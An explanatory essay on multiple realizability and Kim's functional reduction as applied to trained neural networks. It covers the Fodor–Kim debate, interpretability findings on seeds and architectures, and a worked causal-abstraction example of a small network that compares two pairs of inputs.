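# Multiple realizability and functional reduction in neural networks

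## Trained networks, their variants and the idea of multiple realization

Multiple realizability is the thesis that a single higher-level kind, such as pain or memory, can be realized by different kinds of lower-level states. Hilary Putnam introduced it into the philosophy of mind in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he was arguing against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, and Putnam thought it very unlikely that they all shared one physical-chemical state when in pain. Philosophers have argued ever since about what this means for reduction, which aims to explain a higher-level science in terms of a lower-level one. Jaegwon Kim's functional reduction is one proposal for doing so despite multiple realizability. A scientist would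 define a property by its causal role, find whatever fills that role in a given type of structure, and explain how it does so.

Artificial neural networks are a good place to examine this dispute because researchers can observe and manipulate them in ways they can't with brains. Nobody can record every neuron in a brain during a task, or set each neuron to a chosen value and observe the effect, but researchers routinely do both with artificial networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only computing resources limit this access. Researchers can also train the same network many times from different starting points, which has no equivalent in animals such as octopuses.

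### What a network is, and what training settles

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. One common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer that uses ReLU computes h = ReLU(xW), where x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights and h is the outgoing list. The numbers in h are the layer's activations. For instance, a single unit with weights 1 and −1 has activation 1 when its inputs are 3 and 2, and activation 0 when they are 2 and 3 or 2 and 5.

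A network's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with every input. Two different states of one network are therefore two sets of activations, and two different networks of the same design are two sets of weights.

A network's architecture is its design before any training, including how many layers there are, how wide they are and what connects to what. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward between steps. The transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps a running list of numbers for each position in a text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this list as a shared channel: each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it, so the state after any layer is the initial encoding of the text plus everything the layers so far have added. Components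 called attention heads bring in information from other positions, while MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of weighted sums and non-linear functions) transform the information at one position. A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, for example two attention heads and the connections between them.

Before training, a network's weights are random, so its outputs are effectively random too. A training program runs the network on examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. No engineer writes the algorithm that the trained network will run. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers therefore have to find out empirically what a network has learned, and the field that does this by studying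 weights and activations is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Another seed, another architecture

A program generates a network's "random" starting weights from a number called the seed. Running the same training recipe with a new seed produces a new network.

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained language models from the openly available Pythia family. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, they added nine training runs to the existing one. They kept the architecture at each size, the code, the documents and the training settings (such as the number of steps) the same. They varied the seed, which changed the starting weights and how the program shuffled the documents and packed them into batches. Because the program shuffled the documents before packing them, each run had its own sequences of text, cut from the same documents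 in different places.

When two networks are trained from different random seeds, there is no reason to expect their individual weights to match. Their behaviour may not match exactly either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that smaller language models trained from different seeds diverge in the probabilities they assign to the next word and never converge again. So the claim that two retrained copies "do the same thing" nearly always means that they do approximately the same thing.

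Changing a network's architecture is a more fundamental change than retraining it from a new seed. If one network has two layers and another has six, a given weight in the smaller network has no obvious counterpart in the larger one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats an architecture as a set of variables and a setting of the weights as the functions that link them. Retraining changes only the functions, while moving to a new architecture also changes the variables.

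### Realizers

A watch is an everyday example of multiple realization, used in *on multiple realization* (2017) on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). Something is a watch because it keeps time, which a spring and gears or a digital circuit can do. Each mechanism is a realizer of the kind "watch", meaning a lower-level thing that plays the role that defines the higher-level one. In a neural network, the realizer may be a particular pattern of activations that plays the role of one step in an algorithm, or it may be the whole network, which plays the role of the algorithm.

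Multiple realization requires realizers that differ in kind. Two watches that differ only in strap color do not qualify, since the strap has nothing to do with keeping time. It is harder to judge whether two networks with different weights differ in kind, and much of the dispute depends on that question.

Multiple realization also differs from multiple realizability, which requires only that a kind could have different realizers. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers both by referring to a kind that has relevantly different physical realizers "actually or possibly". In its example, humans have memories in virtue of the hippocampus and bees in virtue of structures called mushroom bodies, so memory already has two realizers, assuming it is one kind in both animals. An implanted silicon chip that stored memories would be another realizer, but so far it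 is only a possibility. Water, by contrast, has only one realizer, since all water is H2O and all H2O is water.

Whether an argument needs actual cases of multiple realization or only possible ones depends on what it is meant to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that possible cases were enough for philosophers concerned with whether mental kinds are identical to physical kinds, because on their view an identity that could fail does not hold at all. Philosophers who were guided by the brain sciences wanted actual cases.

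The gap between possible and actual realizers is unusually small for neural networks, because anyone who can work out a suitable set of weights can enter them directly. Such constructions show what could exist, but they leave open the more informative question of whether ordinary training produces different kinds of realizers without anyone steering it.

### Three ways to be many-to-one

When people say that "many networks map to one algorithm", or that a high-level description is "many-to-one", they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

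In a single trained network, many states can correspond to one value of a high-level variable. Suppose an algorithm for comparing shapes contains a variable with two values, "same" and "different". The network's activations are real numbers, so a vast number of distinct activation patterns must all count as "same". Geiger and colleagues describe abstraction as ignoring lower-level distinctions while keeping cause and effect intact. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses John Bickle's term for the same relation, multiple realizability "in a token system over times", and calls it the more radical type.

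Multiple realization within a single network is radical, but also very common, because almost any useful summary of a complicated system maps many states to one. A gas at a fixed temperature passes through countless arrangements of molecules with the same average kinetic energy, yet the reduction of temperature to molecular motion is still a textbook success. A many-to-one map from the states of one network therefore cannot show, on its own, that the higher level is irreducible.

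Retrained copies of a network relate differently to an algorithm, because each whole network is a realizer. The copies have the same architecture but different weights. The nearest biological comparison is between two members of one species whose brains share a general plan but differ in their fine wiring. The worry about watch straps is most serious here. Two copies whose weights differ only in the eighth decimal place are surely not realizers of different kinds, and two copies that carry out the same step by unrelated means probably are, but the actual cases lie between these extremes.

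Networks with different architectures can also run the same algorithm, and this comes closest to what Putnam had in mind with his octopuses. Bickle calls it multiple realizability "over physical structure-types". In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) reverse-engineered small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group (for example, to work out which single reshuffling of five objects equals two reshufflings in a row). They found one general algorithm across differing architectures, with details that varied from network to network.

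### The same answers by different routes

Sun and Toneva's main test case shows why two networks can produce the same outputs on the same inputs without running the same algorithm.

The task is to decide whether a list of n whole numbers, each between 1 and n, contains every number in that range exactly once. For n = 3, the list 3, 1, 2 passes and the list 1, 2, 2 fails. One method is to sort the list and check that odd and even numbers alternate. Sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, which alternates, while 1, 2, 2 is already sorted and has two even numbers side by side. Another method, which doesn't require sorting, is to replace each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and look for repeats. This turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1, which has no repeat, and 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1, which does. The two methods give the same answers through steps that have little in common.

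Sun and Toneva wrote six such procedures for lists of ten numbers. Four begin by sorting, and two rely on counting or on spotting duplicates. They turned each procedure into a small transformer, using a programming language whose instructions correspond to transformer operations. For each of these transformers, they trained 100 variants under the constraint that the original procedure remain a correct causal account of the network's internal computation. The 600 variants had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and all scored above 96% on the task.

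The scores alone are not enough to assign these networks to their six groups, but the activations distinguish the groups much better. Sun and Toneva measured how closely linear transformations could map one network's internal states onto another's. They used this to calculate a similarity score, which is high when this method cannot tell two networks apart. Pairs of networks running the same procedure scored high. Pairs running different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs made up of a sorter and a network from one of the other two groups averaged 0.01.

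So two networks can match in input and output without running the same algorithm, and one algorithm can have a hundred realizers with different weights and architectures. Both results concern what is possible. Sun and Toneva chose the algorithms and forced the networks to follow them. That was the right design for testing a measuring tool, but it cannot show how often training from scratch would produce the same variety.

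The middling figure of 0.43 leaves it unclear whether the four sorting procedures are four algorithms or four versions of one, "sort the list, then check it", and nothing in the networks settles the question. Geiger and colleagues note that computations can generally be described at several levels of detail. In their example, "stochastic gradient descent" names a very general training method, "Adam" names a more specific version of it, and a working program must also specify details such as the size of each step. A claim that two networks run the same algorithm, or a count of the ways an algorithm is realized, is therefore incomplete until it specifies a level of detail. If that level is coarse enough, the claim of sameness becomes empty, because all 600 networks satisfy the description "produce the right answer".

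### Universality, and the choice between Fodor and Kim

Interpretability researchers discuss a version of this issue as the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar data learn similar things. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis from a strong one. In the weak form, such networks share general principles or kinds of algorithm, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. In the strong form, they share the same features (internal representations of particular concepts) and circuits. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, judged that the evidence then available favoured only the weak form.

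Multiple realization in the philosophical sense could occur among similarly trained networks only if weak universality holds and strong universality has exceptions, so that the networks share an algorithm but implement it with different mechanisms. If strong universality held without exception, each algorithm would have one realizer, much as water has H2O. Without even weak universality, the networks would have no common algorithm to realize.

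Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim would interpret that situation in opposite ways. Fodor would treat an algorithm that recurs across different networks as a kind in its own right, and the science of such algorithms as autonomous, with its own kinds and laws that no catalogue of weights and circuits will replace. Kim would treat the algorithm as a role that different structures fill, and would explain it locally, by showing how the machinery in each family of networks fills that role. The question is which interpretation the evidence supports in networks whose workings researchers have analyzed.

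## Fodor's argument for autonomy and Kim's reply

Putnam's 1967 argument about pain in humans and octopuses was directed at brain-state theorists, who identified every kind of mental state with a brain state. Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) quotes Putnam on what this identity would require for pain. There would have to be a physical-chemical state that is possible in the brain of every creature that can feel pain, and impossible in any creature that cannot. Because the theory covers every kind of mental state, a critic needs only one exception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

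Jerry Fodor turned this into an argument about reduction, and extended it from psychology to every science above physics.

### Money and the missing bridge law

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, starts with an exact account of what reduction would require. A special science is any science other than basic physics, such as economics or psychology. Suppose one of them has a law that events of kind S1 bring about events of kind S2. Reducing that law to physics takes two bridge laws, which match each special-science kind with a physical kind, and a physical law that connects the two physical kinds:

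- Special-science law: S1x → S2x
- Bridge laws: S1x ⇄ P1x and S2x ⇄ P2x
- Physical law: P1x → P2x

Given all of these, the special-science law follows from physics, because every S1 event is a P1 event, P1 events cause P2 events, and every P2 event is an S2 event.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic generalization that bad money drives out good. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, explains that if two kinds of money have the same face value but one is worth more in itself, people hoard the more valuable kind until it drops out of circulation. Germans hoarded gold this way in the 1920s, after large quantities of paper money entered the economy.

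To reduce Gresham's law, a physicist would need a physical kind that matches "monetary exchange". But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a check. No physical kind groups these together. The best available bridge statement has a list on its right-hand side, where ∨ means "or":

Sx ⇄ P1x ∨ P2x ∨ … ∨ Pnx

A law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones, so the list must include every physical form that money could ever take, which makes it open-ended. Fodor concluded that such a list is very unlikely to be a natural kind of physics, which is roughly a class that figures in the laws of physics. On his view, a statement that links a kind to a mere list is not a law, so the reduction fails because it has no bridge law.

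One objection is that the separate physical laws covering each item on the list can be combined into a single law. If P1 events lead to Q1 events, and P2 events lead to Q2 events, then anything that is P1 or P2 leads to something that is Q1 or Q2. Fodor accepted the logic but denied that the result is a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat, but he did not think it was a further law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. He admitted that nobody is strictly obliged to agree, and that he was explaining kinds in terms of laws and laws in terms of kinds.

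The argument also depends on bridge laws holding in both directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Richardson objected in 1979 that Ernest Nagel's classic account of reduction needs only one-way statements, such as "anything in this neural state is in pain". Such statements can be true even if pain is multiply realized.

Fodor's scheme has an advantage over classical reduction because it makes sense of exceptions. Economic laws have exceptions, while the laws of basic physics (he assumed) do not. On his scheme, one physical version of an S1 event may not lead to anything on the S2 list. Physics explains why the economic law failed in that case, and economists can still keep the law.

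### Physical events without physical kinds

Fodor's argument did not make him a dualist. He accepted token physicalism but rejected type physicalism, two doctrines that philosophers had tended to conflate. Token physicalism is the view that every event the sciences talk about is a physical event. Type physicalism is the view that every property mentioned in the laws of any science is a physical property. A particular payment, such as handing over a coin, is a physical event, which is all that token physicalism requires. Type physicalism also requires that being a payment be a physical property, which is hard to believe when people can also pay with wampum or checks. Fodor could therefore hold that everything that happens is physical and that economics still has kinds of its own.

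Fodor also proposed a different aim for reduction. He wrote that its main point is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences, and scientists can do that for wampum and then separately for checks. This concession is very close to what Kim would later call reduction.

### Jade

Kim did not dispute that mental kinds have many realizers, and he agreed that a list of very different realizers is unsuitable for laws. He asked why pain should be any more suitable for them than the list of its realizers.

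Kim used jade as his model. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with dissimilar molecular structures, though people once took it for one. If all the millions of green jade samples on record turned out to be jadeite, they would be strong evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite. The claim that jade in general is green would therefore not be well confirmed, even though every sample was green jade. Philosophers call a property projectible when observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. In Kim's view, jade is not projectible because it is a disjunctive kind, "jadeite or nephrite".

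Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, applies the same reasoning to a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped each of 50,000 patients with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If that property were projectible, their records would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though the records contain no information about lupus.

Kim's objection applies only when the kinds joined by "or" are unlike in the relevant ways. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but predictions from one group to the other are sound because the stones are alike in those ways.

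Let Nh, Nr and Nm be the states that realize pain in humans, reptiles and Martians. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, so they take being in pain to mean being in some state that plays the pain role. If Nh, Nr and Nm are the only states that play it, then being in pain is the same as being in Nh or Nr or Nm. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. The pains have this effect because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so Kim saw no reason to expect the same of Martians. If a property's realizers differ too much to support predictions from one to another, the property is unprojectible.

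As Block points out, both sides of this dilemma favor the reductionist. If the list of realizers is a kind, the bridge law that Fodor said was missing exists. If it is not, pain isn't a kind either, so there is no general science of pain that could be autonomous.

### Causal inheritance and local reduction

Kim's second argument concerns causes rather than evidence. His causal inheritance principle holds that when a system has mental property M on some occasion by virtue of having physical property P, that instance of M has exactly the causal powers of P. Human pains therefore have the causal powers of Nh, and Martian pains have those of Nm. Kim also assumed that scientific kinds group things by similarity of causal powers, so human and Martian pains belong to different scientific kinds, since their realizers do. He argued that anyone who denies the principle must believe in higher-level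 causal powers that nothing at the lower level accounts for.

Much depends on how similar realizers must be to form a scientific kind. Two realizers of pain can differ in most of their powers and still share the ones that define the pain role. Kim accepted this but didn't think it made pain a scientific kind. He thought it showed only that we have a single concept of pain, which applies to creatures that share a pattern of causes and effects.

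What survives is local reduction. Kim kept the bridge laws but restricted each one to a type of structure S:

S → (M ⇄ P)

If something has structure S, it is in mental state M exactly when it is in physical state P. One such law covers pain in humans, and another covers pain in reptiles. The general science of pain becomes a set of separate theories, one for each type of structure. Kim wrote that psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science."

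The idea that identities hold only within a domain goes back to David Lewis in 1969. His lottery example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has three statements that conflict: there is only one winning number, the winning number is 03, and the winning number is 61. The conflict disappears once we add that there is one winning number per week, and that 03 won this week and 61 won last week. Similarly, pain can be one physical state in the human nervous system and another in a mollusc's.

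Temperature is the standard scientific example of this, because physicists reduce it separately for each state of matter. In a gas, it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice restricts the molecules to vibrating in place, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. In a plasma, it is something different because there are no intact molecules, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. The encyclopedia credits Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and Berent Enç, among others, with pressing such examples.

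Temperature also poses a problem for Kim, though. Hot objects warm colder ones whether they are solids or gases, and nobody needs to confirm this separately for every pair of materials. So temperature has several realizers and is still projectible. Kim could reply that statistical mechanics also has a general definition of temperature, based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy, so gases and solids are more alike than jadeite and nephrite. That reply is reasonable, but it means that realizers that look mixed at one level of description may look uniform at another.

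Kim later replaced bridge laws with functional reduction, in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). To reduce a property functionally is to define it by its causal role, find what fills that role and explain how it does so. In Kim's example, a gene is defined as whatever encodes and transmits hereditary information. Biologists found that DNA does this in living things on Earth, and molecular biology explains how. A bridge law would state that genes and DNA always occur together, but leave open why. Functional reduction leaves no such question, because being a gene is nothing more than doing that job.

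### Fodor's rejoinder

Fodor replied in a second paper, *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997). He thought jade was a poor model for pain. According to Block, he called jade a closed disjunction, because nothing except jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade, and pain an open one, because silicon creatures could feel pain even if none exist. Block was not persuaded that this helps, because Kim's argument gets stronger if pain is equivalent to an open-ended list and such lists are even worse for prediction than closed ones.

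Fodor's better reply, as Loewer reports it, is that confirmation depends on the predicates scientists use and not just on which things those predicates pick out. "Pain" might then be projectible when "Nh or Nr or Nm" is not, even if the two apply to exactly the same creatures. This is true for scientists who don't know that the two are equivalent. But Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, points out that once they do know, any probabilistic theory of confirmation that takes this knowledge into account must treat the two alike. Fodor's reply therefore defends psychology as people practice it now, but it is a weaker answer to Kim's claim about a completed science.

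Fodor's remaining argument was that the special sciences evidently work. They find stable regularities whose underlying mechanisms are physically very different, and he admitted that he had no idea why the world is like that. Loewer recalls a story that illustrates Fodor's view. God gives the angels a list of psychological laws, and when they ask which physics he would like, he says he doesn't care as long as those laws come out true.

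Loewer finds this immensely implausible. If everything consists of physical things and the laws of physics are complete, there is nothing left for extra laws of economics to govern. He describes a more modest position, on which the special sciences have their own concepts and methods but physics alone generates the patterns they describe. Someone who holds this position can agree with Fodor about nearly everything economists do, while denying that the laws of economics add to the laws of physics.

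### What narrow kinds lose

Kim's local kinds can become very narrow. If human brains differ, "human pain" must be replaced by one person's pain, and if that person's brain changes, by that person's pain at a particular time. Kim accepted this in principle. He thought that, in practice, people are alike enough for neuroscientists to generalize about them, and that if they weren't, each person's psychology would still be reducible to that person's neurobiology.

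According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block had worried since 1978 that kinds narrow enough to match neural kinds would leave psychology unable to state most of the generalizations that hold across different realizers. In his later paper, he tries to explain why such generalizations exist. He argues that laws of nature limit how anything complicated can be built. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films but nothing with a teacup's structure could do so in reality. Natural selection, learning and design then push separate systems towards similar solutions within those limits. For instance, schoolchildren learn fractions by different routes but end up with much the same understanding.

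Block infers that only some properties should carry over between realizers. The psychologist Roger Shepard described one that seems to. The probability that a creature treats a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between the two, both for pigeons seeing colors and for people hearing Morse code. A property that probably does not carry over was observed in American pilots in the Second World War. In unpressurized planes their sinuses expanded, and they felt pain again from old dental work done without anesthetic. This looks like an accident of human wiring, and there is little reason to expect it in a creature wired differently.

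Block argues that whether pain is a kind depends on which properties are to be projected, and that being a kind is a matter of degree. Even green jadeite gives a little support to the guess that nephrite is green, because stones that people class together by appearance are likely to look alike in some ways. If Block is right, Fodor and Kim were both wrong to treat being a kind as all-or-nothing.

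### Broad explanations and deep ones

Fodor's supporters also argue that higher-level explanations are better. Loewer quotes an example from Philip Kitcher. John Arbuthnot noticed in the early eighteenth century that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. A physicist could in principle trace the molecules involved in every conception and add up the results, but the regularity would still look like a gigantic coincidence. R. A. Fisher's evolutionary account of sex ratios explains why it was not a coincidence.

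Sober agrees that such explanations are valuable but denies that they are objectively better. Scientists want both the breadth of an explanation that unifies many cases and the depth of one that gives the mechanism. He also rejects Fodor's objection to lists. The higher-level law follows from the laws for each realizer, together with statements of which realizers belong to which kind. Sober does not see why an "or" in this derivation should stop it from being an explanation.

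His best example is smoking. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A1 or A2. Write P for smoking and Q for lung cancer. The probability that a smoker gets cancer is then a weighted average:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A1) × Pr(A1 | P) + Pr(Q | A2) × Pr(A2 | P)

Suppose the chemical A1 causes cancer in 20% of those who inhale it and the chemical A2 in 10%. If half of smokers inhale A1 and the other half A2, the overall rate is 15%. If manufacturers change their tobacco so that nine smokers in ten inhale A1, the rate rises to 19%, although neither chemical has become more dangerous. The generalization that smoking causes cancer at a rate of 15% was true before the change, but someone who knew only that rate could not have predicted that it would stop being true, whereas someone who knows about A1 and A2 can work out the new rate.

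This undermines the idea that details about realizers are irrelevant whenever a higher-level law is available. The broad generalization is still useful, though, since "don't smoke" is good advice on either mixture.

### Autonomy of kinds and autonomy of method

Philosophers have often concluded from multiple realization that scientists can study the mind without studying brains. McGrath and Russin (2024) reject this inference in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*. They distinguish ontological autonomy, in which a higher-level science has kinds that match no lower-level kinds, from methodological autonomy, in which scientists can investigate those kinds without looking at what realizes them.

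Chess illustrates the difference. People play it with wooden pieces, on screens and by mail, so checkmate is not a physical kind, and analyzing the wood would not teach anyone the rules. But two players' games could look much the same even if one player searches through thousands of continuations and the other recognizes familiar patterns. Examining a player's machinery may be the quickest way to find out which method that player uses, even if the same method could run on completely different machinery. Whether studying one realizer is informative therefore depends on what other evidence there is, not on whether the kind has many realizers.

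Fodor's own account of exceptions supports the same conclusion, since an economist who wants to know why a law failed in some case has to look at a lower level. Neuroscientists have also used lower-level knowledge in practice. In a 1999 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale showed that researchers worked out the component tasks of vision by using knowledge of brain areas and comparing several species. Fodor was right that special sciences have often proceeded with little attention to physics, but multiple realization does not guarantee that they will.

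### What each side predicts about trained networks

Suppose researchers have established that trained networks from two families with different architectures run the same algorithm. Fodor and Kim would both expect that, within each family, researchers could explain how the weights implement it. Fodor asked for explanations of this sort, and Kim remarked that Fodor avoided calling them "reductions" only because he had a narrower model of reduction in mind. Because they agree on this, reverse-engineering one network, however thoroughly, can't settle their dispute.

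Fodor and Kim disagree about what researchers may infer from one family of networks to the other. Suppose networks in the first family make a characteristic error when the input is unusually long. If the algorithm is a kind in Fodor's sense, that is some evidence that the second family will make the same error, with occasional exceptions explained by the details of particular networks. Kim would advise examining the second family's mechanisms before drawing that conclusion. If they work differently, he would expect the regularity to hold only in the first family, just as evidence about jadeite does not support conclusions about nephrite.

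The test is fair only if the regularity goes beyond the algorithm's definition. Every network that sorts a list puts the numbers in order, just as every sleeping pill causes sleep, and Kim can explain such facts by what the words mean. The two families' realizers must also differ in kind, by some defensible standard. If they share a mechanism, a successful prediction from one family to the other is like a prediction from one sample of jadeite to another.

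Block's position implies that training pushes networks to converge, much as learning does in children, so regularities that help with the task should carry over between families, while quirks of the machinery mostly should not. Block also expected complicated functions to leave less room for variation than simple ones. This suggests that networks trained on demanding tasks should resemble one another more closely than those trained on easy tasks, which many different mechanisms could perform.

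Sober's arithmetic applies when a single family of networks contains more than one mechanism. If switching off a component stops an unwanted behavior in most networks with one circuit but in few with another, the success rate across the family depends on how common each circuit is. A change to the training recipe could alter that mixture, and therefore the overall rate, even if each circuit still responded the same way.

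## A small network that compares two pairs

Comparing the realizers of an algorithm requires an exact account of what it takes for a network to run that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a causal account and illustrate it with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". The answer is yes for two circles followed by two squares, because the objects match in both pairs. It is also yes for a circle with a square followed by a triangle with a star, because the objects differ in both pairs. The answer is no for two circles followed by a square with a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, while pigeons have not.

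### A circuit with seven variables

The obvious method is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues write this as a circuit. Its inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4 are each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 match and 0 otherwise. For example, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0.

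This circuit is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism. A mechanism is a function that computes a variable's value from the values of other variables. Running the model means applying the mechanisms in order, starting from the inputs, until every variable has a value.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Suppose we hold B1 at 1 while the input stays 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair still differs, but the rest of the circuit behaves as if the pair matched, so C changes from 0 to 1. A causal model specifies what would happen under interventions as well as what happens in normal runs.

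### The same task in thirteen variables

The network has four inputs (X1 to X4), two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, Y. In the first hidden layer, two units handle each pair:

- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)

When each input is 0 or 1, the units (H1, H2) have three possible states. The state is (1,0) when the first pair is 1, 0, and (0,1) when it is 0, 1. When the pair's two inputs are equal, both differences are zero and the state is (0,0). So "first pair differs" has two realizers and "first pair same" has one.

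Write s for H1 + H2 and t for H3 + H4. The second hidden layer then computes ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s), s and t. The output unit adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and applies ReLU:

Y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99s − 0.99t)

An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no.

| First pair | Second pair | s | t | Sum before the final ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
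| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| differs | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| same | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

At least one version of the paper prints the last two output weights as +0.99, which can't be right, because two differing pairs would then give 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer no. In *Causal Abstraction*, a longer account of the theory, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe a bigger network for the same task, and their output formula subtracts the corresponding terms.

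With inputs of 0 and 1, |s − t| alone would be enough. The −0.99 terms matter when inputs can be other numbers. If the first pair differs by 3 and the second by 1, then |s − t| is 2, which alone would wrongly give a no. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the sum below zero and gives the right answer. The network still gets two differing pairs wrong if one difference is more than 199 times the other.

### When the two levels match

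To compare the circuit with the network, we need to match their parts and translate their values. Each A corresponds to one X, B1 to the units H1 and H2 together, B2 to H3 and H4 together, and C to Y. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. Geiger and colleagues set B1 to 1 when H1 equals H2, B2 to 1 when H3 equals H4, and C to 1 when Y is zero or less.

Call the network L, for low-level, and the circuit H, for high-level. Let τ be the map that translates a full set of network values into circuit values, and ω the map that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. The circuit is an exact transformation of the network if, for every network intervention i that ω covers,

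τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the circuit with it. The two results must be equal. The maps must also cover every state of the circuit and every intervention on it under consideration.

Both systems answer no for the earlier input 1, 0, 1, 1. Setting (H1, H2) to (0,0) in the network makes s, t and Y all 0, which changes the answer to yes. The matching intervention on the circuit sets B1 to 1, which also changes the answer to yes.

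A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables, as B1 has H1 and H2. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any constructive abstraction breaks down into three operations. One drops variables, here the whole second hidden layer. Another merges several variables into one, so that H1 and H2 become a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers. The third introduces multiple realization by merging values, so that (1,0) and (0,1) both become "differs".

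The table is enough to show that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network for inputs of 0 and 1. The first hidden layer can be in nine states, three for each pair, but everything after it depends only on s and t. Each of the nine states therefore corresponds to one of the four rows, and the circuit gives the right answer in every row.

### A state that no input produces

The state (1,1) is missing from this list. H1 is positive only when X1 is larger than X2, and H2 only when X2 is larger than X1, so no input can make both positive. An experimenter can still set both units to 1 directly.

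The translation rule classes this state as "same" because the two units are equal. But s is now 2, and the network and the circuit disagree whether or not the second pair matches. If the second pair matches, Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs no, while the circuit outputs yes because both pairs count as "same". If the second pair differs, the sum is 1 − 2.97 = −1.97, so the network outputs yes and the circuit outputs no.

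The match therefore holds only for states that the network reaches on actual inputs. Geiger and colleagues include this restriction in their account of constructive abstraction, and the longer paper leaves the translation undefined for all other states.

A better rule counts the first pair as "same" when s is 0 and as "differs" when s is above 0. It agrees with the original rule on every state reached in normal runs, but it classes (1,1) as "differs", which is how the rest of the network treats it. We therefore can't choose between the rules by watching normal runs, and have to look at what the next layer does with H1 and H2.

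### What Fodor and Kim could make of it

Fodor could point out that, in terms of the states of individual units, "the first pair differs" is a disjunction, "(1, 0) or (0, 1)". If inputs can be any real number, the disjunction is infinite, because each size of difference adds two states. A difference of 0.3, for example, adds (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). The generalization that the answer is no whenever exactly one pair differs is simple to state in the circuit's vocabulary but clumsy to state in terms of unit states.

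He could add that the broader description identifies the cause better. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues recall Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one. Saying that the network answered no because H1 was 1 and H2 was 0 is misleading in the same way, since (0,1) would have led to the same answer.

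Kim could reply that the two realizers share a lower-level property. H1 and H2 have identical outgoing weights, so the next layer depends only on the sum H1 + H2, which is the same for (1,0) and (0,1). Kim's procedure then works in full. B1's role is to register whether the first two inputs match and to affect the answer accordingly. In this network, H1 + H2 fills that role, with zero meaning "same", and the arithmetic above explains how.

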